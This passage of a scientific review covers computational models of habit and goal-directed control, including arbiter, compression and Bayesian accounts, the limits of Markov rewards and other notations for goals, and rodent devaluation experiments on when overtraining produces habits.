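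The idea that habits come from repetition is at least as old as the reward-based account it opposes. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* points out that Thorndike also stated a law of exercise, which says that people tend to repeat previous actions regardless of reward.

### Weighing habit against expected reward

The goal-directed controller holds an expected reward $Q_a$ for each action. A third component, the arbiter, calculates how much the available actions differ in expected reward and how much they differ in habit strength:

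$$g=\sqrt{\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big(Q_a-\bar{Q}\big)^2}\qquad\qquad h=\sqrt{\sum_a \big(H_a-\bar{H}\big)^2}$$

$\bar{Q}$ is the average expected reward, weighted by how often the agent takes each action, and $\bar{H}$ is the plain average of the habit strengths. If $g$ is large, the agent's choice makes a real difference to its reward. If $h$ is large, the agent has a strong habit. The weight on habit is then

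$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,w_g g\,-\,w_h h\,-\,w_0}}$$

and the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{D_a}$, where

$$D_a = w\,\beta_h H_a + (1-w)\,\beta_g Q_a$$

The constants $w_g$ and $w_h$ set how strongly each quantity affects the arbiter, $w_0$ is a fixed bias, and the two $\beta$s put habit strength and reward on a common scale.

Suppose pressing is worth 1 and not pressing is worth 0, with $w_g$ and $w_h$ both at 5 and no bias. Early on, the rat presses half the time and has no habit either way, so $g$ is 0.5, $h$ is 0, and habit gets about 8% of the weight. Later, the rat presses 99% of the time, $h$ has risen to 0.69, and habit gets 95%. Some of that shift comes from $g$, which has dropped to 0.1 even though pressing is still worth 1, because the formula gives little weight to not pressing, which the rat now rarely does.

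With this model, *Habits without values* reproduces four findings. One is that an overtrained agent keeps pressing the lever after outcome devaluation. The goal-directed controller keeps separate expectations for different kinds of reward, so it can respond as soon as the pellets are devalued. But after overtraining it has little influence on behaviour, and $H$ contains no information about the pellets.

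The agent also keeps pressing after contingency degradation. When food arrives whether or not the rat presses, both options have the same expected reward and $g$ falls to zero. The goal-directed controller then favours neither option, and the arbiter gives even more weight to habit. An agent with little training has no habit strong enough to keep it pressing.

Animals also form habits sooner on interval schedules than on ratio schedules. On a ratio schedule, the lever delivers a pellet after a certain number of presses. If that number is ten, a rat that goes from 20 to 40 presses a minute gets four pellets a minute instead of two. On an interval schedule, the lever delivers a pellet for the first press after a certain time has passed. If that time is a minute, the rat gets about one pellet a minute at either speed. Miller and colleagues simulate this by treating the action as a rate of pressing.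 On the interval schedule, expected reward differs little between rates, so $g$ is small and habit takes over earlier.

The last finding is perseveration, the tendency of people and animals in repeated-choice tasks to repeat recent choices whatever the result. A value-based model has to add this tendency separately, but in this theory the habit system produces it.

In a chapter based on an earlier version of the model, Miller and colleagues also simulate a reversal. One action yields a reward half the time and the other never does, and after 1,000 trials the reward probabilities swap. The goal-directed controller soon favours the newly rewarded action, but the habit strengths still favour the old one until the agent has consistently chosen the new one for some time.

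The model matches the general pattern of results, but much of that match is due to the arbiter. The habit rule has one adjustable parameter, while the arbiter and the choice rule add five. A model with cached values and a similarly flexible arbiter might do better than the plain model-free agent.

### Habits as sequences of actions

Practice may also combine several actions into a single choice. Dezfouli and Balleine proposed in 2012 that a habit is a chunk, a series of actions that the agent carries out as one unit. A rat that has often approached the lever, pressed it and gone to the tray could come to make one decision instead of three. Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues (2018), in *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, explain that the agent no longer evaluates each action within the sequence. If the sequence stops leading to the goal, the agent breaks it up and evaluates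 the actions separately again.

This account doesn't need cached values for single actions, because a planner can choose among whole sequences. It also predicts that if a light comes on to show that the lever is disconnected, a rat in the middle of its routine should mistakenly press anyway, while a rat that hasn't started should stay where it is. Miller and colleagues' model doesn't distinguish between starting a sequence and continuing one, because habit strength acts on every choice separately.

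Devaluation is harder for the theory to explain. A rat that evaluates whole sequences by their outcome should refuse to start one that ends in spoiled pellets. If it still presses, either the press falls inside a sequence already under way or the rat has a stored value for the whole sequence. The second explanation relies on cached values again, but for sequences instead of single actions.

The theory gives researchers signs of habit to look for besides a failed devaluation test, which an animal can also fail because it is confused or has forgotten what the lever does. A reviewer of *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* cites a later list of signs by Balleine and Dezfouli, which includes fast execution, movements that hardly vary, and chunking.

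### Compressing a policy

In linear reinforcement learning, the agent pays a cost for departing from its default policy. Compression theories have the same general form. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\lambda\,D(\pi,\pi_0)$$

where $R$ is reward, $\pi_0$ is the default policy, $D$ is a measure of how far $\pi$ departs from it, and $\lambda$ is the price of departing. Compression theories also say where the default comes from.

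In the version that Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman call policy compression, the default is the agent's average behaviour across all situations. The agent incurs a penalty for every bit of information about the situation that it uses in choosing. Suppose a rat should press left under a green light and right under a red one. If the lights are equally common, the correct policy requires 1 bit per choice. If green is on 90% of the time, it requires 0.47 bits. Always pressing left would then be correct 90% of the time without using any information about the light, so a rat may do that if the penalty per bit is high.

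Compression taken to its limit produces an agent that ignores its surroundings, but a habit is a response to a particular situation. The theory therefore describes habits only if the agent still responds to some cues while ignoring others.

*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) gets this result with a different measure of simplicity. Under this principle, the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the model and its errors. For example, someone might describe a year of commuting as "the 8.15 train, except on these eleven days". A longer rule could cover more of the exceptions, but it would be better only if it shortened the list of exceptions by more than the length it added to the rule.

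Here the data are the agent's own good solutions to its tasks. The default policy is the short rule, and a separate control policy $\pi$ makes the exceptions. Together they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\lambda\,\big[L(\pi_0)+L(\pi\mid\pi_0)\big]$$

$L(\pi_0)$ is the complexity of the default policy. $L(\pi\mid\pi_0)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, the same measure of departure that Piray and Daw use. Both policies are neural networks that receive the same inputs. Random noise in the default network makes it hard to carry detail, so the network tends to keep only what predicts the control policy well. The control policy always determines the final action, so there is no arbiter.

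In one simulation, the agent learned to walk to whichever of two places a cue indicated, and the cue indicated one place more often. The full agent could reach either. When Moskovitz and colleagues removed the control network, the agent went to the more frequent place regardless of the cue, much as some patients with damage to the front of the brain head for familiar destinations. The remaining default network had learned to ignore the cue. In the Stroop task, the default network learned to respond to the written word and ignore the ink colour and the instruction. The full agent could still name the colour, but more slowly when the word conflicted with it.

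The same penalty explains the lever results. After short training, the control policy can stop pressing a lever that is no longer rewarding. After long training, the default policy favours pressing, and the penalty for departing from it is large, so the agent tends to keep pressing. Removing the default network weakens this tendency. The agent also perseverates when choosing between two options whose rewards drift, unlike an agent trained only to maximise reward.

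In Miller and colleagues' model, the habit is learned from the actions the agent took, whereas this default is learned from the control policy's action probabilities. The difference is small in the long run. If the control policy presses 80% of the time, $H$ will hover around 0.8, and the default will approach 0.8 more smoothly. The complexity penalty matters more, because a compressed default may never learn the response to a rare situation and would apply the common response there instead. Miller and colleagues' model stores a separate entry for each situation, so 50 repetitions produce an equally strong habit whether the situation is rare or common.

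Compression also gives a reason to have habits even if thinking took no time or effort. When Moskovitz and colleagues gave their agent a new goal in a familiar kind of environment, it learned faster than the same agent without the penalty, because it started from a simple summary of past solutions.

The account is less definite about what a habit should look like. The two-step task is a human choice task with common and rare transitions, used to separate model-based from model-free control. In this task, the control policy behaved like a planner and the default policy like a model-free learner, but only with carefully chosen settings. Over much of the range that Moskovitz and colleagues tried, the patterns were mixed, and either policy could show either pattern. People and animals also produce mixed patterns, which gives the theory some support, but allowing so many patterns makes it harder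 to refute. On this account, an agent can also look model-free without storing any values, if it has copied a policy shaped by reward.

### Habit as a prior

Bayesian theories treat habit as an expectation about what one will do. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what someone believes before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the belief after taking it into account. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, by Bogacz (2020), treats the habit system as the source of the prior, the probability of each action in the current situation. The goal-directed system supplies the probability that each action would yield the reward the animal wants. The animal then picks the action that is most probable given that reward:

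$$P(a\mid R,s)\;\propto\;P(R\mid a,s)\,P(a\mid s)$$

Suppose a rat habitually presses a lever four times a minute, and each press brings one food pellet. The rat is now full, so the goal-directed system favours zero presses. If both systems' probabilities follow bell curves and the systems are equally certain, the best compromise is two presses a minute. If the habit system's variance is a quarter of the goal-directed system's, the best compromise is 3.2 presses a minute.

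Each system learns from its own error:

$$\delta_{\text{goal}} = R - Qa \qquad\qquad \delta_{\text{habit}} = a - H$$

Here $a$ is the rate of pressing, $Q$ the reward expected per press and $H$ the habitual rate. A missing pellet changes only the goal-directed error. The full rat that presses 3.2 times instead of its usual four has a habit error of −0.8, so the habit weakens slightly and the rat presses a little less next time. Repeating this gradually undoes the habit. Collingwood shows that, for actions the agent either takes or doesn't, this learning rule is nearly the same as Miller and colleagues'.

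Bogacz assigns the two errors to different groups of dopamine neurons, and recordings from mice have since tested this proposal. He also proposes that the goal-directed error contributes to planning. When a hungry rat sees a lever, reward is available but the rat has no plan for getting it, so the error is large. The resulting dopamine makes neurons that represent possible actions easier to excite. Dopamine subsides once the rat has a plan it expects to work.

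Collingwood extends the habit rule to continuous time to make action prediction errors easier to recognise in recordings. The error signal should rise when the animal makes an unexpected movement, dip when an expected movement does not occur, and stay the same when a reward is omitted. With training, it may also shift from the movement to an earlier cue, depending on how far ahead the habit system predicts. A recording without a response to the cue would therefore not rule the signal out.

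Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, define the prior and posterior over an "intention" rather than directly over movements. An intention is a short list of numbers that a shared network turns into movement. Their agent, a simulated robot that navigates by sight, computes its habitual intention from what it sees, in a single pass. To get the goal-directed intention, it also needs an image of the goal, and it has to search for an intention that it predicts will lead there. Because both intentions feed the same network, habitual behaviour can also use motor skills that the robot learned while pursuing a goal.

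During training, a Kullback–Leibler penalty pulls the habitual and goal-directed intentions together. When the robot acts, it averages them, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. For example, on a scale where 0 means "turn left" and 4 means "turn right", suppose the habitual intention is centred on 0 and the goal-directed intention on 4, with a standard deviation of 2 for the latter. If the habitual intention has a standard deviation of 4, the average is 3.2, close to what the goal requires. Once practice has narrowed that standard deviation to 1, the average is 0.8. The robot can also stop searching early when the combined intention is already precise, which saves computation.

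This kind of habit depends on reward, because reward signals train the whole system, including the networks that produce the habitual intention. The robot's habit stores a distribution over intentions and no value, but it would have developed differently without reward.

*Active inference and learning*, an earlier paper in the same tradition, treats habits as the parts of goal-directed behaviour that stay the same across occasions. Miller and colleagues describe a simulation of this kind in a T-shaped maze. At first, the agent checks a cue that shows which arm holds the reward. After about 18 trials, it is confident enough to go straight to that arm. By observing its own behaviour, it also learns which move usually follows which, and can eventually act on those expectations alone.

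| Theory | What the habit copies | What carries a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Actions taken | Nothing; an arbiter sets the weights |
| Policy compression | Average behaviour across situations | Information used about the situation |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Action probabilities of the control policy | Complexity of the default and departures from it |
| Bogacz | Intensity of actions taken | Departures from the habitual action and the desired reward |
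| Han and colleagues | Goal-directed intentions | Departures from the habitual intention, and errors in predicting what the robot will see |

### The case for keeping values

Pauli and colleagues defend value-based habits but agree that standard model-free learning wrongly predicts a quick response to contingency degradation. One of the two changes they propose is to let the learning rate fall as the agent gains experience of a stable task. Ten unrewarded presses reduce a cached value of 1 to 0.35 at a learning rate of 0.1, but only to 0.90 at a rate of 0.01. In an experiment, the slower decline could look very much like a habit that is insensitive to reward.

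Their other change is to add repetition. Once a reward is fully predicted, the reward prediction error is zero and the cached value stops growing, but each further press could still strengthen the link between stimulus and response. Behaviour would then depend on a weighted mixture of the cached value and the strength of that link. In the earlier example, where both start at 0.65, an equal mixture falls to 0.55 after ten unrewarded presses, while the cached value alone falls to 0.23.

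A falling learning rate makes each change smaller but does not reverse it, so an unrewarded repetition should still weaken the action, if only slightly. With the mixture, such a repetition can strengthen or weaken the action, depending on the weights, but adopting it means accepting most of Miller and colleagues' position. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes a common intermediate view, in which repetition builds the association and reward affects how quickly it forms.

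Some of the evidence is hard for both sides to explain. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue associated with an outcome prompts people or animals to work for that outcome. Mild devaluation, such as letting them eat their fill, left the cue's effect intact, but strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted it. As with the spoiled lemonade, this is easier to explain if people can override a habit with effort than if the habit is simply insensitive to its outcome.

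A planner with no habits might still fail the devaluation test. Garrett and colleagues (2023) simulated an agent that groups its experiences by the hidden circumstances that seem to have produced them, then plans using the relevant group. It can treat the session in which the pellets made it ill as a different situation from the lever sessions. After long training it keeps pressing the lever, because in its model of the lever sessions the pellets are still good. It refuses the pellets when they are offered directly, as real rats do.

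## Theory: how a goal can be represented

In the theories so far, the researcher gives the planner its goal as a reward function. But some goals are hard to write as numbers, such as walking home by a different route from the one taken to work, or running a marathon without getting injured. The notation for a goal affects which goals an agent can have, how easily it can plan for them, and whether a person can read them.

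### The reward hypothesis and goal states

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the field's usual assumption that any purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward.

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning uses a very simple reward of this kind. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, writes it for a goal state $g$ as

$$R_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s=g\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

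Suppose the task ends when the agent reaches its goal $g$, and the discount factor is 0.9. A three-step route is worth 0.9³ = 0.73 and a five-step route 0.59, so the agent takes the shorter one even though the reward function has no term for distance. A designer can give the agent a new goal by changing only $g$.

A goal state specifies where the agent should end up but not how it should get there. "Reach the park with a coffee" fits this form only if the state records whether the agent has a coffee. "Reach the park by a route I haven't used this week" fits only if the state records the routes the agent has used this week.

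### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what she wants from a learning agent, Bob, but can tell him only through rewards. One way for Alice to define a task is to list the policies she would accept. A reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also have equal values. The reward must be Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest step.

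Some tasks cannot meet this condition. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, starting in room 1. Each room has a left and a right lever, and the agent moves to the other room whichever one it presses. Alice wants it to press the same side in both rooms. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rewards in the two rooms, the policy of pressing $x$ in room 1 and $y$ in room 2 has the value

$$V(x,y)=\frac{R_1(x)+\gamma R_2(y)}{1-\gamma^2}$$

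Adding the values of the two acceptable policies gives

$$V(L,L)+V(R,R)=\frac{R_1(L)+R_1(R)+\gamma\,[R_2(L)+R_2(R)]}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Together, the two unacceptable policies, $(L,R)$ and $(R,L)$, contain the same four rewards as the two acceptable ones, so the values of each pair have the same sum. But if each acceptable policy were worth more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have the larger sum. Therefore, no choice of rewards or discount factor can express the task. Abel and colleagues prove this for the opposite case, in which the agent should act differently in the two states.

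The reward for a press in room 2 can't depend on what the agent did in room 1. But if the state also records the last press, Alice can give a reward of 1 for pressing the same side again. The result therefore limits rewards for a given description of the state, and a richer description can remove the limit.

For a similar reason, no Markov reward can express "always walk in the same direction" on a grid if the state contains only the agent's position. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains that any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies must also be optimal. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, so is going north from some squares and east from others. For the same reason, no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

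To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no matching reward function. These sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Tasks that people care about are not random sets of policies, so the experiment doesn't show how often a designer would run into the problem.

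Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that, for any finite environment, finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. However, Alice has to know which environment Bob will be in, because some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. A Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

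- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone who thinks justice and mercy can't be compared violates this.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
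- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some weighted coin that gives an apple or chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their worth by a number between 0 and 1. That number can depend on the experience.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, and together they guarantee a numerical utility for each complete history. The fifth lets the agent build that utility one step at a time:

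$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is the next experience and $h$ is everything after it. An experience can shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse their order. The two-room task requires such a reversal, because after pressing left in room 1 the agent should prefer left in room 2, and after pressing right it should prefer right.

Goals with a constraint can violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants to maximize profit while keeping average energy use at or below 1 unit per trip. Plan A earns 5 and uses 1 unit, while plan B earns 10 and uses 2, so the firm must prefer A. Now suppose the firm flips a coin to choose between carrying out its plan and leaving the taxi parked, which earns and uses nothing. Both plans now meet the limit on average, and B earns more, so the firm now prefers B.

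Aversion to risk can also cause problems. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether its second reward is 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation in its total enough, it should choose the opposite of what it just received, so that the total is always 1, but to do this it has to remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to the fifth condition and note that adding the first reward to the state fixes it.

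People often break the standard rules of rational choice. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goal is distinct from how they pursue it, so making poor choices doesn't necessarily mean the goal is irrational. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't establish whether people's goals satisfy all five conditions.

Another way round the limits is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) starts from the mirror image of the two-room task. In the two-room task, Alice could give red points for pressing left in room 1 or right in room 2, and blue points for the other two presses. The policies that earn both colours are exactly those that press the same side in both rooms. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressive power requires violating at least one of the conditions.

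### Form and meaning

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, borrow a distinction from linguistics, where two sentences can differ in form but mean the same thing. They treat the reward numbers in reinforcement learning as the form of a goal and the resulting preferences over policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged.

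They slightly overstate the 2021 result by implying that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. The original theorem shows this only for some environments. In an environment with a single state, for example, Alice can always give a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest.

Two representations of a goal can mean nearly the same thing but differ in usefulness. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" lead to similar behaviour, but it is easier to start planning from one dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid.

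People can also combine goals, and Abel and Ho use a rat to show why combining the behaviours for those goals doesn't work. In one situation, the rat wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece. In another, it wants the big piece and a small pink piece. Suppose the blue piece lies to the left of the direct path to the big one and the pink piece to the right. The best route bends left for the first goal and right for the second. The average of these routes goes straight to the big piece and misses both small ones. A rat that combines the goals before planning will find a route that collects all three pieces.

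An agent that stores only policies may have a good habit for each of two goals and still have no useful policy for pursuing both. The robot that Han and colleagues built averages a habitual and a goal-directed intention, so it has the same problem if the average of two sensible intentions is not sensible.

Reward shaping is meant to change a goal's form while keeping its meaning. The designer adds small rewards for progress, so that the agent doesn't have to wait until the end to learn whether it is doing well. Abel and Ho's example is a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, tries to beat the previous day's time. If the runner gets a point for every minute of improvement and loses nothing for slowing down, the best strategy is to run five minutes faster one day, five minutes slower the next, and repeat, which earns points forever without bringing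 the runner any closer to the four-hour goal.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 what form the extra reward must take to avoid such loops in general. The designer gives each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a measure of how promising it is, and adds

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each step. When the agent adds up these extra rewards with discounting, each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. If the potentials are bounded, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every policy loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. For the runner, this means that getting slower has to cost points as well.

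### Goals as programs

Standard reinforcement learning tasks have fairly simple goals, such as reaching a place or winning a game. To handle the goals people make up for themselves, *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) represents each goal as a short program that takes a record of behaviour and returns a score.

Researchers collected goals by asking each participant to invent a single-player game with a scoring system in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys. Participants could explore the room, play their game and revise it. After excluding duplicates, unclear descriptions and games that broke the rules, the researchers translated the remaining 98 games by hand into a small programming language. Every program specifies what the player has to do and how to score it. Some also specify how to set up the room or when the game ends.

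The program for a throwing game, for instance, checks for three stages in order: the player holds a ball, the ball moves while nobody is holding it, and the ball is in the bin. An interpreter turns the program into a machine that tracks the player's progress through these stages. The score can therefore depend on the order of events, which a Markov reward on the positions of objects would not capture.

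The games had a lot in common. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 distinct building blocks, such as "the player holds an object at some point". The five most common made up nearly half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. Participants also relied on common sense about objects. Many proposed throwing balls and stacking blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

The researchers then built a model that writes new games. It learns to score how human-like a program is by comparing each real game with 1,024 damaged copies, in which a random piece of code has replaced part of the original. It then repeatedly alters and recombines programs, keeping the best-scoring one in each of 2,000 categories. The categories depend on features such as how many kinds of throwing or stacking a game includes. The human games fell into only 47 of these categories.

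A separate group of 100 people rated real and generated games on seven scales, including fun, creativity and how human-like the game seemed. Ratings of generated games from the same categories as human ones did not differ significantly from ratings of real games on any scale. Generated games from categories without a human example seemed less human-like, harder to understand and less fun. Some combined parts that each made sense but didn't belong together, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks.

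Raters agreed rather poorly, so the study could have missed modest differences between real and generated games. It also tested goals that suit the notation, because participants had to invent games with a score. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a goal like "I want to do well in school" does not obviously translate into a program.

### Goals that decide which experiences are the same

In all these notations, you describe the states of the world before you write down the goal. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) proposes that the goal should determine the states. Suppose there are six ways to walk to the park. If you only want to get there, you can treat all six routes as one. If you also want a coffee on the way, they fall into two groups, those that pass the café and those that don't.

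Like Bowling and colleagues, Amir and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories. Two distributions belong to the same "telic state" if the goal ranks them equally. In the two-room task, this separates histories with matching presses from those without. The ranking doesn't have to satisfy the fifth condition, so the definition covers goals that no Markov reward can express.

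An agent pursues a goal by changing its policy so that the histories it is likely to produce move closer to a desirable telic state. Distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in theories of default policies. Amir and colleagues also use this measure to choose goals. A good goal divides experience into telic states that the agent can reach from its default policy through a series of limited policy changes. If a state is too far away, the agent adds an intermediate one. For example, a chess player in the opening cannot plan all the way to checkmate, but can aim to control the centre.

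Real agents can't detect tiny differences in probability, so Amir and colleagues treat two distributions as equal if their chances of success are close enough. This step in the mathematics needs more work, because the rule doesn't divide the possibilities into separate groups. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, a 90% chance counts as equal to 94%, and 94% counts as equal to 98%, but 90% does not count as equal to 98%. The prediction that such agents will learn long sequences with rare rewards faster than ordinary ones has not yet been tested.

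### Choosing a goal by expected prediction error

Gershman considers how an agent could choose its own $g$. If it picked the goal with the highest value, it would keep choosing the nearest one it could reach. In Gershman's proposal, the agent uses a "subjective function", a standard for choosing goals that depends on the agent's own state. The example Gershman develops is the expected sum of discounted reward prediction errors:

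$$U_g(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\delta_t\Big]=V_g(s)-\hat V_g(s)$$

$V_g$ is the value the agent's policy would achieve for goal $g$, and $\hat V_g$ is the agent's estimate of it. In the sum, each prediction error adds the discounted estimate for the next state and subtracts the estimate for the current one, so all the estimates except the first cancel, as the potentials do in reward shaping.

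For a fixed goal, seeking prediction errors leads to the same behaviour as seeking reward, as long as the estimate stays fixed or changes slowly. The two can lead to different behaviour when the agent compares goals. Suppose a nearby goal has a true value of 0.9 and the agent knows it, so $U$ is 0. A less familiar goal has a true value of 0.6, but the agent's estimate is only 0.2, so $U$ is 0.4 and the agent chooses it. Once the agent has learned that goal's true value, $U$ falls to 0 and it switches to another goal. A goal that the agent knows to be impossible also has a $U$ of 0.

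Such an agent can't easily cheat by declaring everything rewarding, because it would come to expect those rewards and the prediction errors would disappear. Gershman also connects the idea to people's tendency to get used to good things and to children making tasks harder for fun.

The formula doesn't specify how the agent can find $V_g$, though. If the agent knew this true value, it would have no reason to keep a wrong estimate. In practice it would have to predict where it is likely to do better than expected, perhaps from recent progress on similar goals. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm and leaves open how well it would work with very many possible goals.

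### Power, planning and readability

Davidson and colleagues' interpreter is based on the reward machine, a set of stages with rules for moving between them and a reward for each move. A machine for the coffee errand would have the stages "no coffee yet" and "has coffee", and would reward reaching the park only in the second stage. Linear temporal logic instead uses operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to set conditions on a whole sequence of events.

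*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) ranks temporal logic above reward machines because temporal logic can describe behaviour that never ends. By contrast, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare how the notations rank policies and find that each can express tasks the other can't. A temporal logic formula is either true or false of a sequence, so it ranks policies by their chance of making it true, whereas a reward machine can also give more reward for doing better. Subramani and colleagues conclude that none of the 17 notations they compared is both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise.

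| Form of goal | What it can express | Planning | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal state | One place or situation to reach | Standard methods | Easy if the states have clear names |
| Markov reward | Preferences that meet the five conditions | Standard methods | Single numbers mean little |
| Reward machine | Also progress through a fixed set of stages | Standard methods, with the stage added to the state | Short machines can be drawn as diagrams |
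| Temporal logic | Order and timing, including endless behaviour | Usually needs translation into a machine first | Error-prone for people |
| Reward-producing program | Order, counting and scoring rules | Depends on the program | Untested as code |
| Telic states | Any ranking of distributions over histories | Worked out for small examples | Untested |

There is little evidence for the last column, though designers need it if they want people to check an agent's goals. In *STL* (2023), 62 people judged whether rules written in a form of temporal logic would make a robot behave as required. On average they were right only 45% of the time, and they tended to be overconfident.

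*Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) describes a survey of 25 people in which breaking a long temporal logic formula into levels made it quicker to read and reduced mistakes. However, all the participants had a scientific or technical background, and the researchers excluded those who did badly on the objective questions, so the result may not apply to most users.

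Davidson and colleagues avoided the problem by having the language model GPT-4 translate each program into ordinary English before anyone rated it. Their raters found many of the games easy to understand, but they were judging the English descriptions rather than the programs. A reader who relies on such a translation also has to trust that it matches the program the agent will follow.

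## Animal experiments on the shift from goal to habit

In *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation*, Adams (1982) trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Some rats earned 100 pellets and others 500. Adams then paired the pellets with illness for some rats in each group and tested all the rats in extinction, when pressing no longer produced pellets. After 100 rewarded presses, rats whose pellets had been paired with illness pressed less than rats whose pellets had not. After 500, the pairing made no clear difference.

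A year later, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found that the training schedule also matters. Rats trained on a ratio schedule responded less after devaluation, but rats trained on an interval schedule did not.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that both results have the same cause. On his account, a rat stays goal-directed as long as it experiences a correlation between how much it presses and how much food it gets. An interval schedule provides little correlation from the start. Long training removes it because the rat settles into a steady rate of pressing and no longer finds out what happens when it presses more or less. If Dickinson is right, repetition matters mainly because it changes the correlation the rat experiences. A theory in which repetition alone builds habits needs something else to explain the effect of the schedules, and Miller and colleagues' model uses its arbiter for this.

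In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink, some for two days and others for seven. All the mice were on the same interval schedule, which averaged 30 seconds. Before each test, a mouse drank as much as it wanted of either the flavour it had worked for or the other one, so it was equally full both times. Mice trained for two days pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after filling up on the other. Those trained for seven days pressed about as much either way.

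The researchers then reversed the link between pressing and reward. The drink now arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and each press restarted the 20-second wait. During an hour of this, the overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so received fewer drinks. They also pressed more in an unrewarded test the next day. Dezfouli and Balleine cited this slow adjustment as evidence against the cached-value account of habits.

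### When long training does not produce a habit

Other experiments have found no such shift. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) found that rats' sensitivity to the outcome seemed to grow with training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats worked for alcohol on a ratio schedule for at least 100 sessions. As a group, they still pressed less after drinking alcohol, though some became less sensitive over time and others more sensitive.

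The schedule probably explains part of the disagreement, but not all of it. Eder and Dignath note that many devaluation studies found no habit after extensive training, including a classic one in which rats learned two actions for two different foods. Daw and colleagues' model predicts that result, because the planner should keep control when there are several actions and outcomes. However, Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training*, trained mice on two levers with two rewards and found that extensive practice made them insensitive to devaluation.

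Seemingly minor details, such as the type of food or the strain of mouse, can also affect whether animals become insensitive to devaluation. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes rats that became insensitive when they worked for sucrose but not for grain pellets, although they pressed at similar rates during training and each group had only five rats. In *Male DAT Val559 Mice Exhibit Compulsive Behavior under Devalued Reward Conditions*, normal mice of one mixed strain remained sensitive even on an interval schedule, unlike mice of a more commonly used strain.

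*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) suggests that an animal may stop attending to an action once cues reliably predict its reward, and that the action can then become a habit. In Bouton's experiments, uncertain rewards prevented habits from forming, while an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings could make an existing habit goal-directed again. The same number of lever presses could therefore produce a habit in one laboratory but not in another.

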